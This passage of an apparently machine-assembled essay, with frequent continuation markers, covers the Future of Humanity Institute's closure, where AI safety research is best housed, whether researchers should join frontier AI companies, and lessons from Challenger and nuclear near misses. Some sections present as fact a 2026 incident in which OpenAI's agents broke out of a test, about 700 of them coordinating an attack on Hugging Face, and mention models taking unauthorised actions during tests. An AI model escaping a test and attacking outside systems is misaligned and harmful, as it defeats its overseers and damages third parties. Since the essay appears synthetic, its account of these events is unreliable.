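FHI's leaders considered joining one of Oxford's colleges, moving to the physics faculty, leaving the university altogether, and appointing a chief executive to manage the institute while Bostrom directed the research. They were reluctant to give up the Oxford name, and none of the plans succeeded. They also asked Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy, which staff said was badly received. By June 2022, staff numbers had fallen back to their 2017 level, partly because GovAI had left.

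In January 2023 Bostrom published, with an apology, a 1996 email that said black people were less intelligent than white people. The university suspended Bostrom during an investigation, then concluded in August that he did not hold racist views and that the apology was sincere. Late that year the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. The Future of Humanity Institute closed on 16 April 2024. Bostrom says the university's stated reason was that it lacked the operational capacity to manage the institute, and that it denied any connection with the email.

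### Whose fault was it?

Sandberg describes FHI's last years as a "gradual suffocation" by faculty bureaucracy, but also admits that FHI caused some of the trouble itself. It didn't invest enough in university politics. Several times its staff badly misjudged how other parts of Oxford would react to a message, and they had too few friends there to warn them. *Thoughts at the End of an Era* compares Oxford to a coral reef with many small holes where odd fish can hide, and FHI to a fish that grew too big for its hole. As it grew, FHI needed to change its relations with the rest of the university.

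*Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* reports some of the neighbours' complaints, drawn from Ough's interviews. FHI staff used Gmail instead of the university's email, travelled without completing risk assessments, and forgot to cancel a SIM card they had bought for a visitor, which left the faculty with a monthly bill. These offences were trivial, but each made work for somebody in a small office. The larger difficulty was that the faculty valued papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued ideas that might improve the world. FHI also grew bigger than the faculty that housed it, and employed far more non-philosophers than philosophers.

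Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks FHI suffered badly for being uncooperative about matters that had little to do with its intellectual freedom. In 2011 its staff regarded the faculty's head administrator as a petty tyrant. Ó hÉigeartaigh started meeting the administrator once a month, and found that nearly everything FHI wanted was possible if it followed the right procedure or told the right person first. The administrator later worked on a public holiday to sort out a visa problem for a researcher's wife. Ó hÉigeartaigh advises unusual organisations to be easy to deal with in every respect that doesn't matter to their mission.

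Others who dealt with the faculty divide the blame differently from Ó hÉigeartaigh. One of them, Carrick Flynn, who worked at FHI for three and a half years and posts as carrickflynn, takes the criticism seriously. Flynn compared the job to being caught between two belt grinders. Ó hÉigeartaigh's success with the administrator came before the institute's rapid growth, and by 2020 a monthly meeting might not have been enough.

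The faculty's chair declined to speak to Ough, and the university answered detailed questions with a short statement that it regularly reviews its research structures. Nearly all of the evidence therefore comes from people who worked at FHI or admired it, and the magazine that published Ough's article receives money from FHI's largest donor. The freeze, the unspent grant and the closure are much better established than the faculty's motive. The charge that it deliberately stifled FHI is the staff's interpretation.

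FHI's staff saw the danger coming. In 2019 they listed possible threats to the institute's existence in a shared document and voted on them, and many people suggested some form of trouble with the administration. Bostrom has since told Ough he wishes he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020. If FHI had left the university then, it would have had around 40 people and most of a very large grant, although Open Philanthropy and the university would have had to agree on what to do with the money.

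### Was the research any good?

An institute can last a long time and have many successors without reducing any risk. Carla Cremer, a former research scholar at FHI, told Ough that a good part of its work was of low quality and perhaps harmful. Cremer objects to treating AI, pandemics and climate change as separate dangers, because the same institutions and incentives can produce several of them. For example, factory farming makes new animal diseases more likely, but pandemic specialists tend to work on better protective equipment rather than on farming. FHI usually replied that a small institute could do little about causes on that scale.

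Seth Baum, who works on catastrophic risks at another think tank, thinks FHI's best-known picture of AI is outdated. Bostrom imagined a single system that is told to make paperclips, escapes control and turns everything into paperclips. AI now seems to be developing as many systems side by side. Baum doesn't call this a mistake, since hardly any useful AI existed when Bostrom wrote, and he credits FHI for backing up its public warnings with serious research.

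More worryingly, the warnings may have sped up the development of advanced AI. Sam Altman, now head of OpenAI, called *Superintelligence* the best thing he had seen on AI risk, and Ough suggests that people like Altman might have been less alert to the power of advanced AI if Bostrom had described it less vividly. This would be an extreme case of the offsets that reduce the value of safety work. Bostrom says it is too early to tell whether FHI did good or harm overall.

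Sandberg himself criticises the institute for developing a shared view of the future that needed more challenge from outside. Several smaller institutes that disagree may therefore be better than one large one, even if the large one has the best people. A funder can encourage this more easily than a director can, because a director tends to hire people who find the institute's questions interesting.

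### Homes outside and inside the university

GovAI is the closest comparison, since it began as part of FHI and left the same faculty to escape its restrictions. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records 40 full-time staff at the end of 2025, up from about 30 a year earlier, with six more due in January. Its spending nearly doubled in 2025 to $11.9 million. In April it moved its main office from Oxford to London to be closer to government and industry. GovAI could not have grown like this within a faculty that limited hiring.

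Independence creates a lot of administrative work. GovAI hired eleven operations staff, including a lawyer, an office manager and two hiring specialists, as well as a new director of operations. About 20% of its spending went on facilities and equipment, including fitting out the London office. GovAI describes 2025 as its first full year of independence, so it evidently relied on another host for some time after leaving Oxford in 2021. It still depends on a few like-minded funders, including the foundation that supported FHI.

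GovAI can do a lot without access to secret models. One of its researchers, Luca Righetti, worked out what a bad result on the kind of test that AI companies run for biological dangers would mean for the public. He estimated that if AI enabled an extra 10% of people with a science degree to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1%. That would mean about 12,000 more expected deaths a year. The estimate is very uncertain, and someone with access to the models still has to find out whether AI gives people that ability.

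CSER stayed at Cambridge, but to remain acceptable to the university it had to compromise between several visions of what it should do. Its founding executive director, Ó hÉigeartaigh, was too junior to have Bostrom's freedom, and he answered to a board of professors who mostly worked in other fields and had other ideas for the centre. Some admirers of FHI think CSER achieved less because of this compromise. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who posts as Sean_o_h and still works with CSER while directing another AI programme at Cambridge, disputes this, and there is no agreed measure that could settle the question.

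A conventional academic style doesn't guarantee an institute's survival either. The Global Priorities Institute opened at Oxford in 2018 to study how to do the most good. It published widely in academic journals, and its trainees went on to leading economics departments. While it was still open, Ough pointed out that it was easier than FHI for other academics to understand and had survived the same faculty's bureaucracy. It closed at the end of July 2025. The closure weakens the idea that FHI would have been safe if it had behaved more like an ordinary institute, though it doesn't show that the faculty was to blame, because the closing notice gives no reason.

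Tests of the newest AI models need a different kind of organisation. METR is an independent nonprofit, so it can hire without a faculty's consent and offer whatever salaries its donors will fund. It has avoided taking payment from AI companies for its evaluations, so that a bad result doesn't reduce its income. METR is free to publish unwelcome findings, but it can test unreleased models only if the companies give it access, and a company that disliked the results could refuse the next time.

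The UK AI Security Institute is part of a government department. The government announced it in November 2023, at the time of the first international summit on AI safety. It can pay technical specialists more than ordinary civil servants earn, and companies have voluntarily given it access to models, though they have an extra reason to cooperate with a government that could regulate them. But the institute is under political control. Ministers changed "Safety" in its name to "Security" in February 2025 and put more emphasis on crime and national security, and a later government could change its aims again or close it.

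| | Who controls hiring and pay | Access to unreleased AI models | Who could end the work | Lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHI | the university | not needed for most of its work | the faculty | 2005–2024 |
| CSER | the university | not needed for most of its work | the university or funders | since 2012 |
| GovAI | its own managers | not needed for most of its work | a few large funders | at Oxford from 2017, outside since 2021 |
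| METR | its own managers | if each company agrees | funders, or companies that refuse access | independent since 2023 |
| UK AI Security Institute | the government | if each company agrees | ministers | since 2023 |

The best home depends on the work. A university is a reasonable place for someone with a strange question and no need for secret models, since it can make the question more respectable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has no university degree, was warning about AI from outside academia before FHI took it up as a major subject, and Ough sees a paper written with Bostrom as the moment those ideas entered academia. Once a subject is respectable and a team wants to grow quickly, the university's name helps less and its hiring rules become a bigger obstacle. GovAI left at about that point. FHI's leaders knew the rules were a problem but found it hard to give up the university's name.

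### What one closed institute can prove

A member of FHI told Sandberg that the institute's success depended on rare people and a particular intellectual culture, and that a manager who copied its structure would fail. This could well be true. Bostrom chose the people and the rules together, so we can't separate their effects. Having few meetings and short contracts may have helped, or talented people may have done well in spite of them. FHI is also a biased example, because an institute that achieves nothing in its first three years usually closes without anyone writing its history.

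The people who give this explanation have an interest in it because it flatters them, but they knew the institute better than anyone else. Sandberg also accepts part of the case for structure, saying that protection from outside demands can help a great deal when the people and culture are right. On this view, people and structure are complements, like the parts of an O-ring product, so good people make a good institutional home more valuable.

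FHI's decline is more informative than its rise because it shows that talent was not enough. In 2020 the institute still had many of the rare people, as well as money and plenty of applicants, but it shrank once it lost the freedom to hire. GovAI started in the same faculty, with much the same culture and the same main funder, and grew after it left. This comparison is the closest the history comes to an experiment, but it isn't a clean one, because governments and companies were becoming much more interested in AI policy during those years, and that might have made GovAI grow in almost any home.

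One case can show that a bad host organisation can waste a strong group, but not that a good one would make an ordinary group strong. Someone considering a post at a small institute inside a larger body would benefit most from finding out who has to approve a new appointment and how long the last one took.

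## Does a safety researcher achieve more inside an AI company or outside it?

The Future of Humanity Institute had money and applicants but couldn't hire. Frontier AI companies can hire quickly and pay very well, and their staff work on models that outsiders haven't seen. But the companies also sell those models and compete to build more powerful ones. A safety researcher who joins may make the next model safer, help the company finish it sooner, or both.

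80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) draws on three surveys of people with relevant expertise and concludes that "it's complicated". 80,000 Hours thinks that a job at one of these companies is the best way for some readers to reduce the risk from AI, but that other jobs there could be extremely harmful.

### Access and influence

Staff at an AI company have stronger models, more computing power and better experimental tools than outsiders, and 80,000 Hours expects this to improve their research in many cases. A commenter on *Have we already lost?* (2026), a LessWrong post about the prospects for AI safety, points out that most worrying behaviours don't appear in small models. Companies also publish some results late or not at all, so an outsider can spend months discovering something that company staff already know.

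Insiders' work is also more likely to be used. An outsider's method makes a model safer only if somebody at the company notices it, believes in it and finds time to apply it. If each of these has a 50% chance, the method has a one-in-eight chance of being used. An employee who can make sure the right people notice the method and believe in it raises that chance to one in two.

A company's practices can also influence its rivals. In 2023 Anthropic adopted a "responsible scaling policy", which tied the development of stronger models to tests for danger. 80,000 Hours thinks this led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar policies the following year. *Have we already lost?*, written by someone who helped write the original proposal for such policies, is less positive. It says that most of the later policies were much less strict and that Anthropic has since loosened its own. The staff behind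 the first policy got rivals to write similar ones, but it is harder to tell how much they changed what those rivals do.

Employees can also put pressure on their own leaders. In July 2026 more than 1,300 people at frontier companies signed a letter calling for tools to slow down automated AI development. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training, partly in response to the letter, while they investigated incidents in which models had taken unauthorised actions during tests. OpenAI nevertheless began training a much more powerful model on 28 August. One more signature would probably have changed nothing, so the letter is better evidence that insiders have influence as a group than that one new employee would.

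80,000 Hours advises against taking a job mainly to change a company's culture. It regards that influence as a bonus for someone whose work would be useful anyway.

### What the company gains

The main objection to joining an AI company is that nearly everyone there helps it build powerful AI sooner, which leaves less time to make the technology safe. 80,000 Hours considers this argument very strong and applies it to staff who promote products or attract investors as well as to engineers.

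The effect of safety researchers is harder to judge, because their work can also speed up AI development. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, one of the best-known alignment techniques, trains a model to give the kinds of answers that people rate highly. It made models easier to control but also much more useful, which arguably sped up the whole field. 80,000 Hours guesses that a lot of alignment research still reduces risk on balance, but says people disagree strongly about which research does.

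The best reply is that an AI system that does what people want is more useful almost by definition, so a researcher who refused to do any work useful to the company would have to give up much of alignment research. The choice therefore depends on the project. Finding out whether a model is deceiving its users probably speeds up the company less than making the model's answers more pleasant.

80,000 Hours also mentions a reply that would justify some acceleration. If AI research slows while the world's stock of computers keeps growing, developers could suddenly have far more computing power later, making progress faster and more dangerous. This reply seems weaker, since AI companies buy so many chips that slower progress would probably also slow the growth in computing power.

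A respected safety team may also make a company look more careful than it is. *Why AI safety should live wherever AI is deployed*, an essay by a security specialist at a software company, repeats this common warning about "safety-washing". *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？*, from the Chinese newsletter 不懂经 (2026), reports that Anthropic invited religious thinkers to discuss the morality of its models but wouldn't explain how their views affected its decisions, and that some of them wondered whether the company only wanted their endorsement.

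However, a company that only wanted goodwill could get it more easily than by employing people who think its product might kill everyone. Such employees can embarrass the company. When Jacob Coxon, who worked on training models, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about extinction, two of its safety leaders publicly agreed with much of it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Even statements like these may not hurt the company much. According to Fortune (2026), sceptics see talk of danger as a way of making the products seem all-powerful.

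### What employees can say and what they come to believe

Hubinger's remarks show that some safety staff can criticise their employer in public, but others have had less freedom. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial pressure to make departing staff sign agreements that stopped them from criticising the company or even mentioning the agreement. Early public accounts of life at OpenAI may therefore be too favourable. Publishing critical research can also be difficult. The American Bazaar reported that Tom Cunningham, an economist, left OpenAI frustrated that it had become more hesitant to publish research critical of AI use.

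Unpublished research can still make the company's own models safer, but it doesn't help other companies with theirs. Secrecy therefore prevents the most good when a method would work on any company's models.

A subtler worry is that people gradually adopt their colleagues' views, and some of the people 80,000 Hours consulted advised against these jobs for that reason. 80,000 Hours doubts that many employees completely reverse their opinions, since the leading companies are at least somewhat concerned about the risks, and notes that colleagues might also change someone's mind with good arguments. Pay also often rises for those who stay, and some people find that this keeps them in a job after they think they should leave. NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?* (2026) reports that Coxon left two months before he was due to receive his shares.

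There is little sign that insiders stop believing in the danger. Samuel Marks, the other Anthropic safety leader who supported Coxon, wrote in a personal capacity that employees in more senior roles are more concerned. When Coxon joined OpenAI in 2023, the work felt like any other mathematical research, as 不懂经 recounts, but by the time he left Anthropic, he was frightened of the models it was about to train.

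Beliefs about what to do may change more easily than beliefs about the danger. Coxon thought that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but felt "locked in a race to get there first", because they trusted no rival to be as careful. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026) he described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help to justify pressing ahead, but he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with competitors. An employee could therefore stay just as worried about extinction and still come to see each step towards it as necessary.

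Published interviews can't establish how often working at an AI company makes people complacent about risk. The nonprofit Palisade Research recorded 22 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and has released 12 of the conversations, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. In a December 2024 survey of 1,489 AI researchers, the median answer was 10% for extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss, though about nine in ten of those invited didn't answer. So these insiders don't sound complacent, but Palisade found them through its own contacts and interviewed a disproportionate number of safety staff. A better test would be to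 ask people for their views before they join a company and again a few years later, and to compare their answers with those of similar people who stayed outside.

### Ten people at a careless company

The value of one more safety researcher also depends on how many the company already has. Shlegeris (2025), in *Ten people on the inside*, imagines a company in a great hurry, whose leaders talk about AI risk but don't take loss of control seriously. Ten of its staff do take it seriously, but they have few allies and a small budget, and can carry on only while leaving them alone is easier for the company than firing them. Their work must be cheap and make almost no work for anyone else.

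Buck Shlegeris, who works at the nonprofit Redwood Research, thinks ten thoughtful people could still substantially reduce the danger from such a company, so every major developer should have at least a few. He says the argument doesn't apply to Anthropic, because many people there would already try to put reasonable safeguards in place and one more would add much less. Anthropic might still be a good place for research that other companies can use.

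Rohin Shah, who works on safety at Google DeepMind, replied that "approximately zero useful things" can be done without disturbing other people's work. Even finding out what another team is doing takes up somebody's time. Another participant agreed, saying that people in a rushed company move on as soon as something barely works, and nobody wants to risk breaking it without a clear benefit. Others feared that the company would keep the ten away from its most important project, or stop hiring people who shared their worries.

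One response to Shah was that he had generalised from Google, whose systems are unusually complicated. Shah allowed for a few exceptions, and thought a well-chosen group might achieve more than ten safety researchers picked at random would. Shlegeris's side accepted that some of the ten would need more political skill than most safety researchers have.

They also disagreed about how much computing power the group would get. At a company with about 1,000 researchers, a group of ten might expect 1%. Ryan Greenblatt, who developed many of the ideas with Shlegeris, argued for 3%, because people across the company would see some of the group's requests as obviously reasonable. Shah guessed 0.3%, because the ten would not be doing the research that uses the most computing power, and the company would value their work less than other people's. If the company spends $10 billion a year on computing,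 these shares would be worth $100 million, $300 million and $30 million respectively. Shah thought even 0.3% was enough for useful safety work, so the disagreement about cooperation matters more.

Suppose a company with no safety staff has an 8% chance of causing a catastrophe. If Shlegeris is right, the first ten people might halve that risk, and each further ten might halve what remains. If Shah is right, a small group may achieve nothing until it has enough support to make colleagues change how they work. The last column of the table assumes getting that support takes thirty people, after which each further ten halve the risk.

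| Safety staff already there | Effect of ten more if every ten halve the risk | Effect of ten more if the first thirty achieve nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 points less risk | none |
| 30 | 0.5 points less | 4 points less |
| 50 | 0.13 points less | 1 point less |

These numbers are invented, but they show why two people who agree about the danger can give opposite career advice. On Shlegeris's view, a researcher should go where hardly anyone works on safety, but on Shah's, the same researcher could waste years there and would do better to join a group just large enough to get its way. Which view is right probably depends on the company. Before joining a very small team, a researcher could ask whether it has ever persuaded another team to change its plans.

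### Is too much talent going to Anthropic?

A few months before Shlegeris's post, the alignment researcher Mark Xu had applied similar reasoning to two companies. In *AI safety researchers might be allocated too heavily to Anthropic*, Xu (2024) argued that more safety researchers should consider working at Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind has plenty of talent and its own computers, so it might well build the most capable models, whereas Anthropic rented its computing power and could lose access to it. Anthropic's stronger safety culture makes it a more pleasant place for safety researchers to work, so it could attract more of them than would be best for the world. Xu had also heard that many safety researchers join Anthropic without considering Google DeepMind, but had no first-hand evidence.

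Some readers thought that concentrating strong researchers in one place might be good, because they teach each other, criticise each other's work and attract more strong researchers, so the benefits could compound. The studies of scientists' deaths and dismissals partly support this, since losing a close collaborator harmed the scientists who remained. They give less support to the idea that researchers have to share an employer, although company secrecy can make it hard to work with anyone elsewhere.

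Another reader asked whether safety at a company is more like O-ring production, which would favour joining the stronger safety team, or more like a layered defence, which would favour joining the weaker one.

Critics also doubted that anyone could influence Google DeepMind, because it is larger and more bureaucratic and answers to Google. One commenter, who had spent tens of hours trying to understand and influence both companies, thought that Google DeepMind was beyond repair but that Anthropic might become the one good company. Another thought that people overestimated Anthropic's lead in safety and that Google DeepMind had done more work on international cooperation.

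Alex Turner, whom Xu named as a member of Google DeepMind's new safety team in the San Francisco Bay Area, later tried to change Google's policy. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) describes a campaign of several months against supplying AI for immigration enforcement and for military use without firm limits. He reasoned that Google wouldn't care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, but might listen if a few nearly irreplaceable people were ready to leave. He approached Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who publicly backed Anthropic in its legal dispute with the Pentagon. As far as Turner could tell, Dean didn't use his position to stop Google from making its own military deal.

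Turner also wrote a 25-page counter-proposal, which the head of Google DeepMind passed to senior policy staff. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026), he had the support of more than 250 employees for a petition. Google signed the deal anyway, and Turner resigned. Google says it still opposes using AI in autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Turner replies that nothing binds it to that position.

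This is one failed attempt, described mainly by the person who made it, and it concerned military contracts rather than loss of control. Giving up a government customer is also a much bigger sacrifice for a company than letting ten people add safeguards that take little effort. Still, the failure supports the critics who thought a safety researcher would have little influence on Google's largest decisions. It matters less to Xu's argument if the researcher's job is to make Google's models safer.

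In April 2026, *Have we already lost?* claimed that Anthropic employed most of the field's "skill-weighted" talent, a measure that counts a very skilled person as more than one. It estimated that in 2024 Anthropic had more of this talent than any other organisation, but less than half of the total. Both claims are one person's estimates, from a post that was written very quickly and gave no data.

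Some readers thought the claim about Anthropic's share of safety talent was exaggerated, since many other organisations work on AI safety. One considered it plausible for technical research but false for governance, policy and public opinion. The headcounts also suggest that the claim could only be true if Anthropic's staff were much more skilled than others. Glass.ai found 373 safety staff at four companies in March 2026, and the 2025 headcount found about 1,000 people elsewhere. If a third of the 373 worked at Anthropic, each would have to count for about ten times as much as everyone else, on average, for Anthropic to have half the total. If all 373 worked there, each would still have to count for nearly three times as much. Either is possible if a few researchers achieve far more than the rest, but nobody has measured that.

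The author doesn't think the concentration of safety talent at Anthropic is necessarily bad. If the best hope is for a careful company to stay ahead and use its lead to work on safety, that company needs the talent. The danger is that Anthropic may be wrong about something important, or let its commercial interests affect its judgement, with too few capable people elsewhere to correct it. Spreading researchers more widely would also provide some protection if another company builds the most dangerous model. Both are reasons for the next good researcher to work elsewhere, provided the other employer would let that person do useful work.

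### Why people leave and what leaving can do

People who have left these companies give different reasons, and outsiders disagree about how to interpret them. Shlegeris had talked to many who thought their employer was too careless. In his experience, most left because they found the work unpleasant and expected to do better research elsewhere, and they hadn't criticised the company afterwards. Others in the same discussion counted about six people who had strongly criticised OpenAI's attitude to risk as they left. A former OpenAI employee said that distrust of the leadership had been a significant reason for leaving but bad safety policies had not.

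New York Magazine interviewed eight former staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in October 2026, and 不懂经 summarises their accounts. Some feared loss of control, some objected to military work, and others thought they could study unemployment and social change better from outside. A common complaint was that leaders listened carefully but never made the changes they promised. In WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), Robinson, who left OpenAI after three and a half years, said its habit of releasing products and learning from the results had worked for chatbots but was far too risky for systems that act on their own.

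These accounts overrepresent people who left unhappy, because they are more willing to speak to journalists. People who stay have reasons to see their work favourably. Nanda told Palisade that he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk, and Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, told viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her. Neither group offers a measurement of how much the safety staff reduced the risk.

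Resigning can also have an effect, and Coxon's resignation is the clearest recent case. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to PBS, and Senator Bernie Sanders responded by promising a bill to pause AI development. Within days, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slowdown. Hiscott and Hendrycks (*AISN #81*, 2026) describe a surge in public attention that began with Coxon's post and grew with the executives' statements.

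Coxon was only partly responsible for the response. The companies were already under pressure because OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face in July, and the employees' letter had followed. Earlier resignations with similar warnings also drew less response. Nolan points out that this time serving staff at Anthropic confirmed some of what Coxon had said. The warning was therefore partly the work of Hubinger and Marks, who stayed. Someone who had never worked at an AI company could not have given it with the same authority.

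Resignations can also weaken opposition inside the company. If the most worried people leave and less worried people replace them, fewer staff will object to the next risky decision. Shlegeris usually advises people against leaving a company that has very few safety staff, though he says it depends on their skills. Coxon's case suggests that leaving does the most good when the person has something specific to report and colleagues who will confirm it.

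### Staying out altogether

Some people think nobody should do work that speeds up AI while there is no plan to make it safe, and they include safety jobs at frontier companies if the research improves the product or helps to excuse the race. 80,000 Hours accepts a weaker rule, which is to avoid work where a main effect is to bring forward AI powerful enough to transform the world. This seems right for safety researchers. If they refused every such job, the most dangerous models would be left to people who worry less about them, and companies show no sign of stopping for lack of safety staff. The case for staying out is much stronger for an engineer whose job is to make models more capable.

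There are now more alternatives to working at an AI company, and some suit people who have already worked at one. Xu warned that a company job might damage a researcher's reputation later, especially after an AI disaster short of extinction. Readers replied that Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Beth Barnes had all worked at frontier companies. Christiano later became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, Irving became chief scientist at its British counterpart, and Barnes founded METR. Their success doesn't rule out Xu's worry, since no such disaster had happened. 80,000 Hours adds that governments and independent testers may distrust people who still own shares in an AI company.

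Government can also impose rules on AI companies, which no employee can do. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight. Robinson wants government to require AI companies to have layered defences like those of airports and nuclear power stations. Such a rule would apply even to the careless company where Shlegeris's ten people have so little power, but somebody inside would still have to carry it out.

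Independent organisations are useful when the public needs a judgement from someone the company doesn't employ. SMARTmania reports that METR and Redwood Research investigated the July attack and found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that around 700 had taken part in the attack. The two organisations could investigate only because OpenAI invited them.

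*Why AI safety should live wherever AI is deployed* makes the case for doing safety work at ordinary companies that use AI. Its author uses the term "factory-gate fallacy" for the belief that safety work ends when a product leaves its maker. Airlines have to run their own safety departments even though they don't build aircraft. US guidance from 2011 makes banks responsible for checking the financial models they use, including those they buy, and for having informed people challenge them. Hospitals report medical device faults that the manufacturers might never see. The author argues that companies using AI need similar staff because many failures appear only when a company connects a model to its own data and gives it permission to act.

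This is a good argument for preventing everyday harm, and the shortage seems real. According to banking figures cited in the essay, 70% of firms use AI agents in some way, but fewer than 12% describe their plans for governing them as well defined and properly funded. The essay also concedes that some work, such as studying a model's internals or protecting it from theft, has to happen close to the model.

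The argument is weaker for loss of control, since the danger can arise before any customer has the model. No bank or hospital could have supervised the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI was running them in its own test. But Hugging Face is an ordinary company, and a good security team there could have limited the damage.

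## What keeps an organisation to its safety aims under pressure?

OpenAI already had safety researchers, a safety committee and written rules for judging dangerous models when its agents attacked Hugging Face. Presumably nobody there wanted the attack. Sociologists who study disasters have found that careful people who follow their organisation's rules can still make very dangerous decisions together, so hiring more careful people may not be enough.

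### Why careful engineers launched Challenger

The best-known case is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. Hours before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the shuttle's booster rockets, warned that cold weather could stop the rubber O-rings from sealing the rockets' joints. They advised against launching below 53°F (12°C). Under pressure from NASA, Thiokol's managers overruled them. The shuttle took off at 36°F (2°C) and broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people on board.

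The sociologist Diane Vaughan expected the Challenger disaster to be a plain case of misconduct, because the official report seemed to describe managers who had knowingly broken the rules to keep to a schedule. But when she read the original documents in the National Archives, she found that NASA had a clear procedure for deciding whether to fly and had followed it consistently, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

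For years, engineers couldn't watch the O-rings during a flight, so they examined them afterwards, worked out what had gone wrong and made a repair. The shuttle kept coming back, and NASA came to regard the O-ring problem as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". People see a warning sign repeatedly, nothing terrible follows, and they start to treat it as normal.

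The safe returns were weaker evidence than they seemed. Shuttles had flown 24 times before that launch. If every flight had a 4% chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still be

$$0.96^{24} = 38\%$$

An organisation could therefore easily build up such a record while running a risk that no airline passenger would accept. The coldest earlier launch had been at 53°F, so the record was almost no guide to a launch at 36°F.

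Vaughan found two other causes. Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision* calls one the culture of production. Tight schedules and budgets had made it routine for engineers and managers to give up some safety to save time or money, so no single decision to do so looked like a breach. The other was that knowledge was split between separate parts of the organisation. AHRQ PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a US health agency's summary for people who work on patient safety, adds that a tendency towards secrecy within each part made this worse.

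On Vaughan's account, more careful managers might have made the same decision. NASA's later history supports her. In 2003 foam struck the wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch, and the damage destroyed the shuttle on its return. The investigators' findings resembled those on Challenger, although NASA had had 17 years to learn from them.

Some people saw the danger and said so, which can make Vaughan's account sound like an excuse for the managers. The engineers lost the argument partly because they had too little data to convince NASA that the launch was unsafe. If NASA had instead required convincing evidence that it was safe, the shortage of data would have kept the shuttle on the ground. An organisation can decide in advance which side has to prove its case, and this matters most when there is little evidence, as is usually true of a new AI model.

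### Are serious accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow thought that some technologies would have serious accidents however well people managed them. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he blamed two properties. Complexity lets small failures combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tight coupling means one failure sets off the next before anyone can step in.

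Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Karl Weick were more hopeful. They and their colleagues studied organisations that do dangerous work with remarkably few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists what this research recommends. Such organisations have several independent channels for communication and decisions, and they let the person closest to a danger act on it. They train constantly, imagine how things could fail, and study near misses as closely as accidents. They also recruit people who will maintain a strong safety culture, meaning the shared habits and assumptions that affect how carefully people do a job and whether anyone dares to stop it.

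The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against the record of US nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). This was a hard test for Perrow's side, because the armed forces had money, discipline and strong reasons to be careful, and no accidental nuclear war had happened. But Sagan found a long series of close calls in formerly classified archives.

During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at a figure climbing the fence, which turned out to be a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped them by driving a car onto the runway.

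In another case the danger came from the safety system itself. The United States had a radar station at Thule in Greenland to warn of Soviet missiles. A bomber circled nearby so that, if the station went silent, its crew could check whether an attack had destroyed it. In 1968 one of these bombers caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. None of them produced a nuclear explosion, but such an explosion could have destroyed the station and looked to commanders like the start of a war.

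The abstract *Limits of safety* sets out three general conclusions that Sagan drew. First, extra safety devices often create hidden ways for several parts to fail together, as at Thule. Second, tight coupling spreads a failure quickly. Third, members of an organisation have their own interests, which limit what it learns from its mistakes. A unit that reports a near miss may lose money or promotions. The first conclusion is a problem for anyone who relies on the layered-defence formula, because each new layer can add a common cause of failure as well as another chance to stop a catastrophe.

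La Porte replied in *A Strawman Speaks Up* (1994) that the high-reliability researchers had never claimed that good organisation could prevent all accidents. They had described how a few organisations kept an unusually good safety record and how much effort this took. He also saw the two bodies of work as complementary rather than rival.

The fact that no accidental war occurred doesn't help much in choosing between them. If the chance of one had been 1% a year, there would still have been a 64% chance of getting through 45 years of the Cold War without one. The near misses are ambiguous too. The officer who drove onto the runway had to step in because a system had failed, but he was also the person closest to the danger and felt free to act, as the high-reliability researchers recommend.

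Engineers have raised a different objection. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) argues that the high-reliability findings are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems. This seems a serious problem for AI, because an aircraft carrier's crew lands planes every day and can learn from thousands of small errors, while an AI company releases a new kind of system every few months. The Hugging Face attack also looked much as Perrow would have predicted, with agents exchanging messages and files far faster than people could have read them.

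Sagan's evidence shows that discipline and backup systems don't guarantee safety, but it doesn't show that safety culture is useless. An AI company could copy the practice of studying near misses at little expense, and could give a tester the authority to stop a training run. But it might not keep these habits once they begin to drive customers away.

### How responsible employees make an irresponsible company

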